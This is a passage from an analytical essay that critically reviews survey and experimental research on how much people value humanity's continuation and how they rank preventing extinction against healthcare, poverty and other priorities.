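The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported the findings as showing that people agree with Parfit once they are forced to look past their gut feeling. Schubert and colleagues are more cautious, but they too doubt that the control answers are people's well-considered views. There is a good case for this reading. Suppose a man prefers the cheaper of two flats until a friend points out that it has no bathroom. He already wanted a bathroom, and the friend only pointed out a fact he had overlooked. The reminder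 could have worked the same way, since anyone can work out that extinction leaves humanity with no future. Schubert said in his talk that the text merely highlighted inferences that respondents could have made themselves.

But no group read a paragraph asking them to remember the victims. When an audience member suggested a version that emphasized suffering, Schubert replied that the researchers had not considered it. If such a paragraph would have cut the share from 23% to 10%, it would be arbitrary to say that only the reminder about the future revealed people's real preferences. The researchers also put the words "the long-term consequences" in bold and asked respondents to "please remember" them. Some people will have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for and given it, particularly as their answer had no consequences for them.

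The reminder could also change answers without revealing or creating any preference, because it includes a factual claim. The researchers told respondents that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people, which some of the control group may have doubted. If losing 80% would probably lead to extinction anyway, or permanently cripple humanity, then most of the future is already lost at that point, and the remaining deaths add much less. A respondent could care about the future just as much before and after the reminder, and change her answer because she had become more hopeful about the survivors.

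Such doubts have some academic support. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) used standard models of population growth to challenge the idea that anyone who gives equal weight to future generations should put extinction prevention first. A later version, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), includes the example of a nuclear war that kills half of all people and destroys half of the world's capital. The survivors have the same wages and wealth per person as before, so in standard models they have as many children each as they would have had without the war, and the population permanently stays at half of what it would have been.

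If a catastrophe that killed 80% of people also removed 80% of all future people, the loss from near-extinction would be 0.8*D* + 0.8*F*. Extinction would add only 0.2*D* + 0.2*F*, so it could not be uniquely bad, however large *F* was. Someone who reasons this way can care more about future generations than about anything else and still give the same answer as someone who never thinks about them. The argument doesn't apply to someone who just wants humanity to continue, because only extinction would prevent that.

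### What more reflective people answered

Schubert and colleagues also gave respondents the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In both public samples, respondents who scored higher were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This seems to support the idea that the reminder revealed a preference people already had. If careful thinkers reach Parfit's conclusion by themselves, the reminder may just supply a thought that hastier people skipped.

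However, the researchers calculated this result across all the versions together. Careful thinkers are probably also careful readers, so they may have paid more attention to the reminder and the description of utopia and responded more strongly to them. That alone would produce the correlation, even if they cared no more about humanity's future than anyone else when they started. Results for the control group alone would be much more informative.

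The correlation is also weak. The British figures are inconsistent, because the reported odds ratio is 1.6 but the coefficient implies about 1.16. The American odds ratio is 1.2. If that is about right and refers to one extra correct answer, solving one more puzzle would correspond to, for example, a 44% rather than a 40% chance of finding extinction uniquely bad. Most of the disagreement between respondents must have other causes.

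A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that people have a strong concern for the future that more thought would bring out. Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching Americans to multiply the size of a disaster by its probability, then asked them to apply this method to extinction. The lesson did not raise the priority they gave extinction relative to issues such as healthcare. Setting priorities is a different task from judging how bad something is, and people may have applied the method poorly. Still, a strong underlying concern for the future would probably have had some effect.

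People devoted to reducing existential risk have presumably thought about extinction more than almost anyone, and 86% of them found it uniquely bad with no prompting. Schubert and colleagues took this as a sign that the question measures something connected with how people behave. That may well be right, although only 28 people answered the control version. These people's answers don't show what the public would conclude after equally long thought, because the researchers recruited them through social media groups about existential risk and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement in which Parfit's argument is well known. People who heard the argument and found it unconvincing had little reason to join those groups. Some who did join had probably seen the three outcomes before and knew what Parfit thought of them.

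The reminder probably did bring out an existing concern in some people. Its central point is true and obvious, and many respondents would surely accept that they had overlooked it. But others will have become more optimistic about recovery or given the answer it hinted at. The 20-point rise among all British respondents is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share whose existing concern the reminder brought out. The researchers asked each person only once, so it is unknown whether even those people would give the same answer a month later.

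### Why the utopia result is different

The utopia version produced the largest shares, but its 77% doesn't measure how many people agree with Parfit once they understand the question, because the researchers had changed what people would lose. A woman who turns down a job at $30,000 may accept it at $300,000 without any change in what she wants. Similarly, respondents might care about the future equally in every version and still think that a future with no war, crime or sadness is a much greater thing to lose.

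Few people seem to expect a future like that. In an early study Schubert mentioned in his talk, respondents expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. He found this encouraging because it suggested that people were indifferent to extinction partly out of pessimism, and a mistaken forecast is easier to correct than a deep moral conviction. He may be right that people are too gloomy, but nobody knows that humanity's future will be free of sadness, so telling respondents that it will be does not inform them. Their answers about a utopia would be informed preferences, in Harsanyi's sense, only if that utopia were actually going to happen.

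The result suggests that about two-thirds of the British respondents would consider the loss of humanity's future worse than billions of deaths if they were certain that the future would be wonderful. A preference-based individualist who thinks humanity's prospects are very good therefore has a reason to think that many people have more at stake in its survival than they realize. If the prospects are mediocre, the theorist should go by the answers to the control and reminder versions instead.

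Even the conditional claim rests on a comparison between two versions that differed in several ways. In the reminder version, recovery after losing 80% of people was only a possibility, but in the utopia version participants read that humanity would return to its original size. Only the utopia version mentioned the loss of all knowledge and culture. The share of people who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 50% to 77%, which could be due to the better future, the guaranteed recovery, the lost culture, or a mixture. Schubert called it "a very strong manipulation" and was not sure that as many people would find extinction uniquely bad with a milder text. An inexpensive experiment could vary the quality of the future, its length and the chance of recovery separately to show how much each matters.

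### Replications and related research

The American study confirmed everything in the British one except the sterilization result, and the student study confirmed the effect of the utopia text. Schubert and colleagues report that five supplementary studies supported their findings. But all of these studies came from the same team, and no independent group seems to have published a replication. The British sample came from an opt-in panel, had an average age of 37 and was only 35% female, so the 23% is a poor estimate of what the British public thinks, though the differences between the versions are probably real.

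Other psychologists have measured concern for the future by asking people how far they agree with the principles of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future should be a moral priority. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) write that some of the general population holds these principles, although few people actively work or donate to further them. People who score high on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale also care more about leaving a legacy, are more aware of threats of extinction, and are more generous towards future generations. This suggests that high scores reflect real concern for the future, but they don't show how people would answer Parfit's comparison. Someone could agree with every statement on the scale and still think that the deaths of 6.4 billion people would be a greater loss than everything that came after.

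## Do people value humanity's continuation itself, or the people who will live?

Wanting future people to live well, if there are any, is different from wanting there to be future people. Suppose Ruth wants the government to bury nuclear waste so deep that it can't poison anyone 10,000 years from now. She cares about the people who will be alive then, but she would also get what she wanted if humanity had died out, because the waste would poison nobody. Many survey questions about the far future measure something like Ruth's wish, which a person can have without wanting humanity to continue.

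### Scheffler's conjecture

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that people care about humanity's continuation far more than they realize. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth and everyone on it thirty days after they die. Scheffler conjectured that many activities would lose their point, because they depend on other people living on after one's own death, which he called the "afterlife". Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists medical research, political activism, building infrastructure and having children among these activities. He thought that art, philosophy and even the pleasures of food and sex might suffer too.

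Scheffler concluded that in some respects the existence of people not yet born matters more to us than our own survival. People know that they will die, yet they still care about curing cancer. In *Death and the Afterlife*, a critical review of the book for Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston agrees that the asteroid could demoralize people apart from how they feel about dying. But the asteroid would also kill Ruth's sons, so she could be devastated without caring about humanity at all.

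Scheffler's infertility case, which he took from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, removes this problem. In the novel, people can no longer have children, and humanity is dying out as the last generation ages. As in the sterilization version of Schubert and colleagues' experiment, the cause of extinction kills nobody. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, James's characters sink into lassitude and depression and lose interest even in food, sex and nature. Scheffler found this believable, and it may be, but it is fiction. As with the sterilization version, the characters' distress could also come from childlessness and worry about their own old age.

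The conjecture combines a prediction about how people would react with a judgment about what their activities would then be worth. Either could be true without the other. A cancer researcher might give up in despair although her work could still help patients who are alive today, or she might cheerfully carry on with a fifty-year project that can no longer help anyone. *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018), a paper in the philosophy journal *Dialectica*, finds Scheffler's case for the prediction compelling but challenges some of his claims about how people ought to react. Surveys can test only the prediction, which is also the part that matters most for preference-based individualism. However, Harsanyi might not count despair that people would no longer feel if they thought more clearly.

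If the prediction is right, many people's hopes for humanity would count even under Parfit's proposal to count only desires about one's own life. A researcher whose life's work comes to nothing when humanity ends, for example, has suffered a setback in her own life. But she then wants humanity to continue at least partly as a means, so that people can benefit from her work. A hairdresser whose customers benefit the same afternoon would have less at stake.

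The conjecture also has little bearing on how long humanity should last. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, Scheffler grants that humanity won't exist forever and says only that most of us take its survival for granted "at least for a while". Finding a cure for cancer is worthwhile only if there will be patients to treat over the next few centuries, but it would be just as worthwhile if humanity ended in 300,000 years as in 3 million. Even if every part of the conjecture were true, it would mostly be evidence that people strongly prefer that humanity not end soon.

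### Would people's own lives lose their meaning?

One survey included a statement close to Scheffler's prediction. In *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues asked roughly 400 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with seven reasons why human extinction would be bad. The last column of the table gives the most natural reading of who or what each reason is about.

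| Extinction would be bad because... | Average | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| it would cause pain to the people who died | 5.59 | People alive at the time |
| we would have failed to protect future generations | 5.57 | Unclear |
| all human progress would be lost | 5.56 | Humanity |
| future people could not have positive lives | 5.39 | Future individuals |
| we would have failed past generations, who relied on us to preserve and advance the species | 5.35 | Humanity |
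| we could no longer create an ideal society | 4.66 | Humanity |
| my life would no longer be meaningful | 4.05 | The respondent |

Scheffler's reason, that our own lives depend on humanity's future for meaning, came last, with an average almost exactly at the midpoint. The standard deviation was 1.98, so there must have been a fair number of people on each side. People with stronger longtermist beliefs were not reliably more likely to agree with it (the correlation was 0.10), so it doesn't seem to be why they want to protect the future.

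This is only mild evidence against the prediction, because the statement is a poor test of it. Respondents may have reasoned that if humanity ended, they would be dead and the question of meaning wouldn't arise. Scheffler's cases are about people who live knowing that the end is coming, and people who have never faced such news may not know how they would react.

If Scheffler is right, people who expect humanity to die out soon after their own deaths should be less interested in long projects than otherwise similar people. Researchers may be able to test this by checking whether the first group saves less, has fewer children or avoids careers in research.

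The other ratings give some support to both kinds of concern. Respondents agreed about as strongly with the reasons about lost progress and failing past generations as with those about the pain of the dying and the lives that future people would miss. Someone who cared only about the welfare of present and future individuals would have little reason to mind failing past generations. But people who agreed with one reason tended to agree with the others, so researchers have to set the two concerns against each other to separate them.

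### A long, narrow future or a short, wide one

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, did so by comparing two futures. In the long, narrow one, a million people are alive at any time and humanity lasts 300,000 years. In the short, wide one, a billion people are alive at any time and humanity lasts 300 years. Both contain the same amount of human life:

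1,000,000 × 300,000 = 1,000,000,000 × 300 = 300 billion person-years.

If everyone lives to 75, each future contains 4 billion lives. Total happiness is also the same in both. Someone who only wants as many happy lives as possible should have no preference, but people preferred the longer future with fewer people alive at a time. The researchers took this as support for their hypothesis that people want humanity to last for a long time, beyond any concern for welfare.

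People could have had other reasons for this choice:

- **Crowding.** They may have imagined that life is better with fewer people around, whatever the researchers stipulated about happiness. This would be an odd worry, since a billion people is only about an eighth of today's population, but respondents may not have made that comparison.
- **A near end.** Three hundred years is close enough for respondents to think of their own descendants. They may have chosen 300,000 years simply to avoid an end that soon, and have no view about anything later.
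- **Progress.** A longer history leaves more time for discoveries and works of art. A million people would presumably make them much more slowly than a billion, though, so it isn't obvious that the long future would achieve more in total.

If worry about crowding explains the result, the result is not evidence of concern for humanity itself, because crowding matters for how well individuals live. A wish for more progress would be a form of concern for humanity. Dislike of a near end could reflect concern for humanity or for people's own families. Asking people to choose between humanity lasting 300,000 years and 3 million, again with equal numbers of lives, would help rule out concern for family, because both ends are too distant for anyone to worry about their great-grandchildren.

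The result comes from a conference abstract that gives neither the number of respondents nor the share who preferred the longer future. It is therefore much better evidence that the preference exists than of how common or strong it is. The researchers planned a follow-up study on whether people prefer the longer future because it gives their own lives more meaning. A positive result would support Scheffler but would also suggest that people partly want humanity to continue for their own benefit.

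### What the Longtermism Beliefs Scale measures

Most of the data about the far future comes from the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, which Syropoulos, Law and their colleagues developed from statements in two popular books on longtermism and suggestions by ChatGPT. They later renamed it the Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence Inventory (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2025). Respondents use sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with seven statements, such as "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time". They rate each statement four times, for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million years from now.

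Among 1,535 Americans, average agreement fell from 79 for 1,000 years to 52 for a million years, with averages of 66 and 58 for the periods in between. The researchers classified people as longtermists if they scored above the same threshold for every period. They first set the threshold at the sample's average for 1,000 years, about 79, and later fixed it at 75. In three samples, 23% of people qualified, compared with 17% in another sample where the researchers added periods of 100 and 500 years.

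After reading a short description of longtermism, 63% of the 1,535 respondents called themselves longtermists, far more than qualified on the scale. That included 87% of those who qualified and more than half of those who did not. The researchers concluded that asking people directly counts too many of them as longtermists, which seems right, since the description gave them little reason to say no.

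Even the 23% does not estimate how many people have concern for humanity. Only one of the seven statements mentions extinction, and agreeing with it also means agreeing with sustainable development goals. Ruth could agree with most of the others because she doesn't want to leave poisoned groundwater behind. A person can also care a great deal and still score low, because several statements are partly about what people today can achieve. Someone who deeply wants humanity to flourish in a million years, but doubts that anything we do now will still matter by then, should disagree that we can steer that future to a better course.

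How much people's concern declines for more distant periods also depends on how researchers ask the questions. In an earlier study, 903 people rated the same seven statements for one period after another, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who began with 100 years gave that period an average of 6.10, and those who began with 10,000 years gave theirs almost the same, 6.05. But when the people who had begun with 100 years came to 10,000 years, they gave it only 5.52. The researchers think that people overstate their concern for the distant future when they have nothing nearer to compare it with. Alternatively, seeing several periods may suggest to respondents that they ought to rate them differently. The comparative answers are probably more useful, because preventing extinction competes with nearer goals.

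### Moral regard for future people

The same team has measured more directly how much future individuals matter to people. In *Caring for present and future generations alike*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) asked 693 people to sort 30 kinds of beings and things into an inner circle of moral concern (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes (1), or outside the moral boundary (0). The list included people living at four different points in the future.

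| | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermists (154 people) | 1.69 | 1.46 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| Everyone else | 1.37 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Family members and others close to the respondent averaged 2.86. Future people as a whole averaged 1.02, well below animals and nature at 1.56. Even longtermists ranked future people below nature and members of other social groups. In *Moral Future-Thinking*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) found the same bias towards the present in five studies with 1,652 people.

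People can put any number of beings in the inner circle, so these scores don't show what they would choose when concerns compete. In another study, Syropoulos and colleagues therefore gave 791 people 100 points of moral concern to divide among 12 categories, two of which covered future people. An equal division would have given those two about 17 points in total. Longtermists gave them 8.4 points on average and gave 61 to people close to themselves, while everyone else gave 4.3 and 70.

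According to Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), people discount future generations because they struggle to imagine them, feel little affinity with them, are uncertain about the future, and hesitate to put it ahead of present needs. The first two explanations apply much more to future individuals than to humanity. A football fan can badly want her club to survive into the next century without feeling anything for the players who will be on the team then. So how much people care about future individuals doesn't establish how strongly they want humanity to continue.

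The two attitudes may still be related. In a study of 521 people, Syropoulos and colleagues measured how much respondents identified with all of humanity, for instance by asking how often they say "we" when they mean people all over the world. Those who identified more with humanity also tended to have more regard for future people (a correlation of 0.31). Perhaps some people care about distant strangers because they see them as members of their own group. It is equally possible that people who are generous towards strangers come to think of everyone as "we".

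### Lives now against lives later

Law et al. (2024) asked Americans to choose between a 50% chance of saving someone alive today and a chance of saving someone in the future. The researchers varied the second chance from 0 to 100% to find where each respondent switched. On average, respondents valued a 50% chance of saving a life now as much as a 58.4% chance of saving one in 100 years, or a 65.5% chance in 100,000 years. If the value of a chance is proportional to its size, they valued a life 100,000 years from now at 50/65.5, or 76%, of a life today.

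That discount is surprisingly mild, but it isn't robust. A reversed version of the task fixed the chance of saving the future person at 50% and varied the chance of saving the present one. On average, a 21.8% chance of saving someone today was enough to match that 50%, which makes the future life worth only 44% of a present one. These averages exclude respondents with no clear switching point, which left 154 of 489 in the original version and 358 in the reversed one. The gap between the two results may therefore partly reflect who was left.

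With a new sample, the researchers raised the number of future people from one to ten. The average value of the future option at 100,000 years rose from 76% to 80% of a present life in the original version, and from 44% to 59% in the reversed one. These increases are far smaller than the tenfold rise expected if people added up lives, and ten people in the distant future still counted for less, on average, than one person today.

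People who care less about individuals the later they live should prefer the short, wide future in Coleman and colleagues' study, because everyone in it lives within the next 300 years, while 99.9% of the long, narrow future comes after that. Participants nevertheless preferred the long, narrow future. Something other than care for future individuals, at least as people ordinarily feel it, must have outweighed this discount. The study is therefore stronger evidence of concern for humanity than it appears to be on its own.

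However, if respondents hardly notice whether an option saves one person or ten, they may have chosen the longer future because they noticed that it lasts a thousand times longer but overlooked that it has a thousandth of the population. Ignoring population need not be a mistake, because someone who wants humanity to continue may not mind how large it is. To find out whether respondents take population into account, researchers could offer the same people futures of equal length but different population. Those who carefully weigh both numbers, and still choose the longer future with fewer people alive at a time when the totals are equal, would show a real preference for duration.

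### Non-human successors

All these questions presuppose that whoever comes later will be human. Some people who want humanity to continue might be content with AI systems or other minds that carried on its science and art, while others might regard that as extinction.

The 693 people who sorted beings into moral circles rated three items on technology and AI. The average was 0.44, lower than the score for a person living 100,000 years from now, even among those who were not longtermists. Respondents who rate AI this low seem unlikely to want it to succeed humanity, but the ratings only measure whether they think AI deserves moral concern. A person could deny that it does and still prefer a planet of machines that preserve human culture to an empty one. The ratings are also old for this subject, since the researchers submitted their paper in September 2023, when AI was far less capable than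 it is now.

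## Where does preventing extinction rank among public priorities?

People who want humanity to continue also want good hospitals, decent schools and less poverty. When a society can't fully satisfy all these wishes, a preference-based individualist needs to know how people weigh the first against the others. Most of the evidence comes from five studies by Coleman and colleagues, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China.

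### Extinction alone and extinction on a list

In a July 2022 survey of 185 Americans, 62.7% agreed that governments and society should make reducing extinction risks their "very highest priority". The median respondent thought the world was spending 2% of its income on reducing these risks and wanted it to spend 11%.

In March 2024, they asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues by how important it is for society to prioritize them.

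| Issue | Average rank (1 = most important) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 | 1.55 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 | 1.64 |
| Improving education | 3.45 | 1.66 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 | 1.77 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 | 2.18 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction in the next 100 years | 5.32 | 2.73 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 | 1.41 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 | 1.39 |

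Extinction came sixth, although its distance from law and order is small enough to be due to chance.

People disagreed a lot about where to rank preventing extinction. If everyone had ordered the eight issues at random, the standard deviation for each would have been 2.29. The ranks for preventing extinction were even more spread out, so many of them must have been near the top or bottom of the list. For example, the results would be roughly the same if a quarter of people ranked it first, two-fifths ranked it last, and the rest ranked it fifth or sixth. The true shares may be different, but a sizeable minority probably ranks it at or near the top.

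### How one public can give both answers

One reason is that people can agree with a statement without giving anything up. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 Americans in July 2018, found that the median respondent rated the government's current priority for preventing extinction at 2.5 out of 10 and thought it should be 6.2. A reader commented that people would probably also want the government to do more about education or healthcare if asked about either one alone. The same doubt applies to the 11% of world income. If people wanted that much for each of the eight issues in the ranking, only 12% would be left for everything else.

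The 2018 survey also suggests that agree-or-disagree questions inflate support. Only 36 people (9%) chose the top of its scale, which meant that preventing extinction should be "the government's number one priority", compared with 63% who agreed with nearly the same idea in 2022, even though neither question mentioned a competing issue. Some of the difference may come from reluctance to drag a slider all the way to the end. But the slider also let people say that extinction deserves much more attention without putting it first. In 2022, someone with that opinion had to either agree or give an answer that could sound like indifference.

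Seeing the alternatives can also reverse a preference. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment about a dispute between neighbours. In one settlement, the participant gets $600 and the neighbour gets $800. In the other, each gets $500. When people saw the two settlements together, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated them one at a time, 71% found the second more acceptable. The paper's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. It isn't obvious whether $600 is a good payment until you see that the alternative is $500, but it is obvious that the neighbour is getting more.

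The theory explains why asking about extinction alone and asking about it in a list can produce different answers, but it doesn't explain why extinction does worse on the list. Extinction sounds terrible even with nothing to compare it to, but without a list people may overlook how much preventing it could take away from hospitals and schools. The theory could equally have predicted the opposite result, because the number of victims is also hard to judge in isolation, and eight billion deaths should look enormous beside car crashes.

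Similarly, about 60% of Americans worry about global warming, but only about 35% say it should be a top national priority, compared with roughly 75% for the economy, according to *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (Yoon and Yang, 2026). Those last two figures add up to more than 100%, so people could name more than one top priority, and most still didn't name global warming.

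Yoon and Yang explain the gap with a mathematical model in which people learn how serious a problem is partly from experience and partly from each other. The share of a group that is concerned about an issue gradually moves towards

(1 − *s*) × *I* + *s* × *f*(*X*),

where *I* is how serious the issue really is, *s* is how much people rely on others, and *X* is the share of the people they listen to who are concerned. The function *f* exaggerates whatever the majority thinks. Everyone notices prices and wages, so *s* is low for the economy, and concern about it is similar across society. For climate change, *s* is high. If two political camps listen only to their own members, one can become very worried while the other hardly worries at all. The economy may then attract more concern overall, even if the two problems are equally serious.

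Nobody has experienced human extinction, so people presumably rely on others even more when they judge it. But the model applies only when two camps disagree, and it isn't clear that extinction divides Americans along party lines as climate change does. Yoon and Yang did not apply the model to extinction, so the model is only a possible explanation of the ranking.

### How likely extinction would have to be

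People who rank preventing extinction low may still strongly want humanity to survive. Ruth might want this more than anything else and still put healthcare first, because she thinks extinction is unlikely and people are ill now. If humanity died out, a preference-based individualist would count her wish at full strength, however unlikely she had thought extinction was.

Coleman and colleagues tried to separate these considerations by asking people for two percentages. The first was their estimate of the chance of extinction this century (or, for the Americans, in the next 100 years). The second, the required likelihood, was how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to be society's top priority.

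| Sample | Median estimate | Median required likelihood | Share whose required likelihood was above their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | 5% | 30% | 71.4% |
| China, 2023 | 15% | 40% | 64.3% |

The differences between the two countries' estimates and between their required likelihoods could be due to chance. In both countries, most people's answers implied that extinction was not yet likely enough for preventing it to be the top priority.

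Some American respondents also contradicted themselves. Of the 185, 116 had agreed that reducing extinction risks should be the very highest priority. But about 132 said extinction would have to be more likely than they estimated for this to be the highest priority, which implies that it should not be. These groups total 248, so at least 63 people, a third of the sample, must have given both answers. Differences between samples therefore can't fully explain the conflict between the isolated question and the more demanding ones. Many people have no settled view about whether preventing extinction should come first.

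The public's estimates of extinction risk can change greatly depending on how the question is asked. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions) put it at 1%. The institute also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate was 5%. But when it gave them examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X chance", their median answer was 1 in 15 million.

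Nobody seems to have asked for required likelihoods in this format. Those likelihoods might fall just as steeply, since people typing a percentage may treat 1% as the lowest sensible answer. So the comparison between the two percentages is more trustworthy than either percentage alone, but it could also change if the format affected one more than the other.

### Is 30% too high?

Coleman and colleagues call the required likelihoods "remarkably high". They are comparing them with expected value theory, in which you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. By that standard, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth as much as saving 100 lives for certain.

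Suppose a government could fund a programme that removes a tenth of the risk of extinction. If the risk is 5% and 8 billion people are alive, the expected number of lives saved is

0.05 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 40 million.

At a risk of 30%, the same programme would save 240 million lives in expectation. So if Ruth would put it first only once the risk reached 30%, she must value the best alternative use of the money at about 240 million lives. It is hard to think of a healthcare or education programme that could achieve so much, and that figure excludes everyone who might live in later centuries.

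However, the result depends on the programme removing a tenth of the risk. If the best available programme removed only a hundred-thousandth of it, it would save an expected 24,000 lives at a risk of 30% and 4,000 at a risk of 5%. A good health programme might well save more than 4,000 people, so Ruth's threshold would be reasonable.

The surveys don't establish how much of the extinction risk people think a given amount of money would remove, because no respondent had to estimate it. In 2022, 92.4% said that humanity could take actions that would at least slightly reduce the risk, but a pessimist could agree with that. In a later study, two-thirds agreed that society could "meaningfully" reduce the risk this century. Respondents also thought that governments could do much more than ordinary citizens (5.78 against 3.04 on a seven-point scale).

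People can also reject the benchmark for moral reasons. Ruth may think that a government owes treatment to citizens who are in pain today, and that it can't withhold that treatment because of a favourable calculation about an unlikely catastrophe. This common view of public duties could justify a high threshold even for someone who thinks extinction would be far worse than any failure of healthcare. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously examine how people weigh present suffering against the future.

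Another objection is that expected value theory can require people to give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Decision theorists call this fanaticism, and the philosopher Jacob Barrett describes it as extremely counterintuitive. But 5% is not a tiny chance, and people can act on it without being fanatical. For example, few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

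Risk aversion could raise or lower the threshold. Some people dislike the risk of spending a lot of money and making no difference, which favours hospitals, while others give extra weight to the worst possible outcome, which favours preventing extinction. A strict precautionary principle, under which no amount of ordinary benefit can outweigh a catastrophe, would set the threshold far below the one expected value theory recommends.

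The phrase "very highest priority" may also have made respondents think of an emergency in which a government suspends everything else, as in a major war. A person could consistently be willing to spend 11% of world income on preventing extinction at a 5% risk but declare such an emergency only at a 30% risk. About a third of Americans in these surveys did not call extinction bad, so many of them had no reason to name a low threshold.

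### Asking about a city first

If people set high thresholds because they don't appreciate how many lives are at stake, making the stakes more vivid should lower the thresholds and raise the priority they give to preventing extinction. Coleman and colleagues tested this in January 2023 with 1,000 Americans.

Half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million if it happened. They said how likely it would have to be before reducing it should be society's top priority. Then they answered the same question about a risk to everyone in the world. The control group answered only the second question. Both groups then rated how they would divide limited resources between reducing extinction risks and each of five other issues: healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. The scale ran from −3 (strongly prioritize the other issue)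 to +3 (strongly prioritize reducing extinction risks).

The researchers adapted the technique, called unit asking, from studies of charity in which people say how much they would give to help one person, and then a group. It is meant to counteract scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a problem without much regard to its size. It doesn't always work. In *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023) described their research on donations as "an unsuccessful quest for scope sensitivity".

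Here it did lower the required likelihood, from a median of 20% in the control group to 9.5% in the other group. The share of people whose required likelihood was above their own estimate fell from 75.1% to 62.7%. But the average priority score hardly changed, at 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the other group. Coleman and colleagues conclude that people don't set their priorities mainly by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would have to be.

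That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The city question moved only about 12% of participants across their own threshold. If each of them had raised their priority score by a full point, the group's average would have risen by 0.12, about as much as it did. A difference that small is too small for a study of this size to detect. A large effect is still unlikely, because the data are compatible with a rise of at most about 0.3 points.

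The required likelihood may also have fallen only because respondents wanted to be consistent. Someone who has just typed 15% for a city can see that they ought to type a lower number for the whole world, and can do so without caring any more about extinction than before. If they largely improvised the number, there is little reason to expect their priorities to change with it.

### Teaching people to multiply

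The researchers also tried to change people's priorities with the short lesson in multiplying a disaster's size by its probability. In March 2023, they randomly assigned 568 Americans to a training group, which took the lesson, or a control group. In one example, a volcano was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands of people, so preparing for an eruption was worthwhile. In the training group, 85.4% of participants solved at least two of the three practice problems. The researchers then told this group to apply the method to the questions about extinction.

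| | Control group | Training group |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of extinction this century | 12% | 5% |
| Median required likelihood | 22% | 20% |
| Share whose required likelihood was above their own estimate | 60.9% | 77.0% |
| Average priority score (−3 to +3) | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The training had no statistically significant effect on the required likelihood or the priority score. It lowered people's estimates of the risk, so more of them thought extinction was too unlikely for preventing it to be the top priority. The researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps practising with unlikely disasters made participants more comfortable giving low probabilities, as the lightning example did in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

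Coleman and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, they may already have been reasoning in roughly the way it taught, or their priorities may be relatively fixed.

The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the results. People who multiply probability by harm should give extinction a lower priority when they come to think it less likely, unless something else changes too. The training group's median estimate of the risk was less than half the control group's, but its priority score was the same. The lesson may have had two effects that cancelled out, making people more impressed by the stakes and less worried about the probability. But in the 2018 survey, too, people's estimates of the risk were only weakly correlated with the priority they wanted the government to give it (0.18 or 0.19, depending on the time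 frame). Rough guesses on both questions would weaken the correlation, but it should still have been stronger if people were already calculating expected values.

The first explanation is more plausible. Solving a practice problem about a volcano is much easier than estimating how much harm extinction would do and how much of the risk a government could remove. The lesson didn't supply those figures, so a participant could multiply correctly and still not know where extinction should rank.

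### Are these priorities fixed?

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research, reported that people's priorities "appear relatively fixed". The 2026 article presents this as only one plausible explanation.

The caution is justified because the priority scores in the two experiments have opposite signs. In January 2023, the control group slightly favoured preventing extinction over the other five issues, averaging +0.54. In March, another control group from the same platform slightly favoured the other issues, averaging −0.68, although the scale and the five issues were the same. The gap of 1.2 points is about 12 times as large as the difference the city question made.

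Small differences between the questionnaires may explain the gap. In January, participants had just read about a risk that would kill everyone in the world, and the priority question repeated this. In March, they had just estimated how likely extinction was, which may have reminded them that it probably won't happen, and the question only listed possible causes. Another possibility is that one study scored the scale backwards, since the two averages are about the same distance from zero. Nothing in the article indicates such an error, but anyone can check the public data. Unless there was an error, the priority people give extinction depends heavily on what they have just read.

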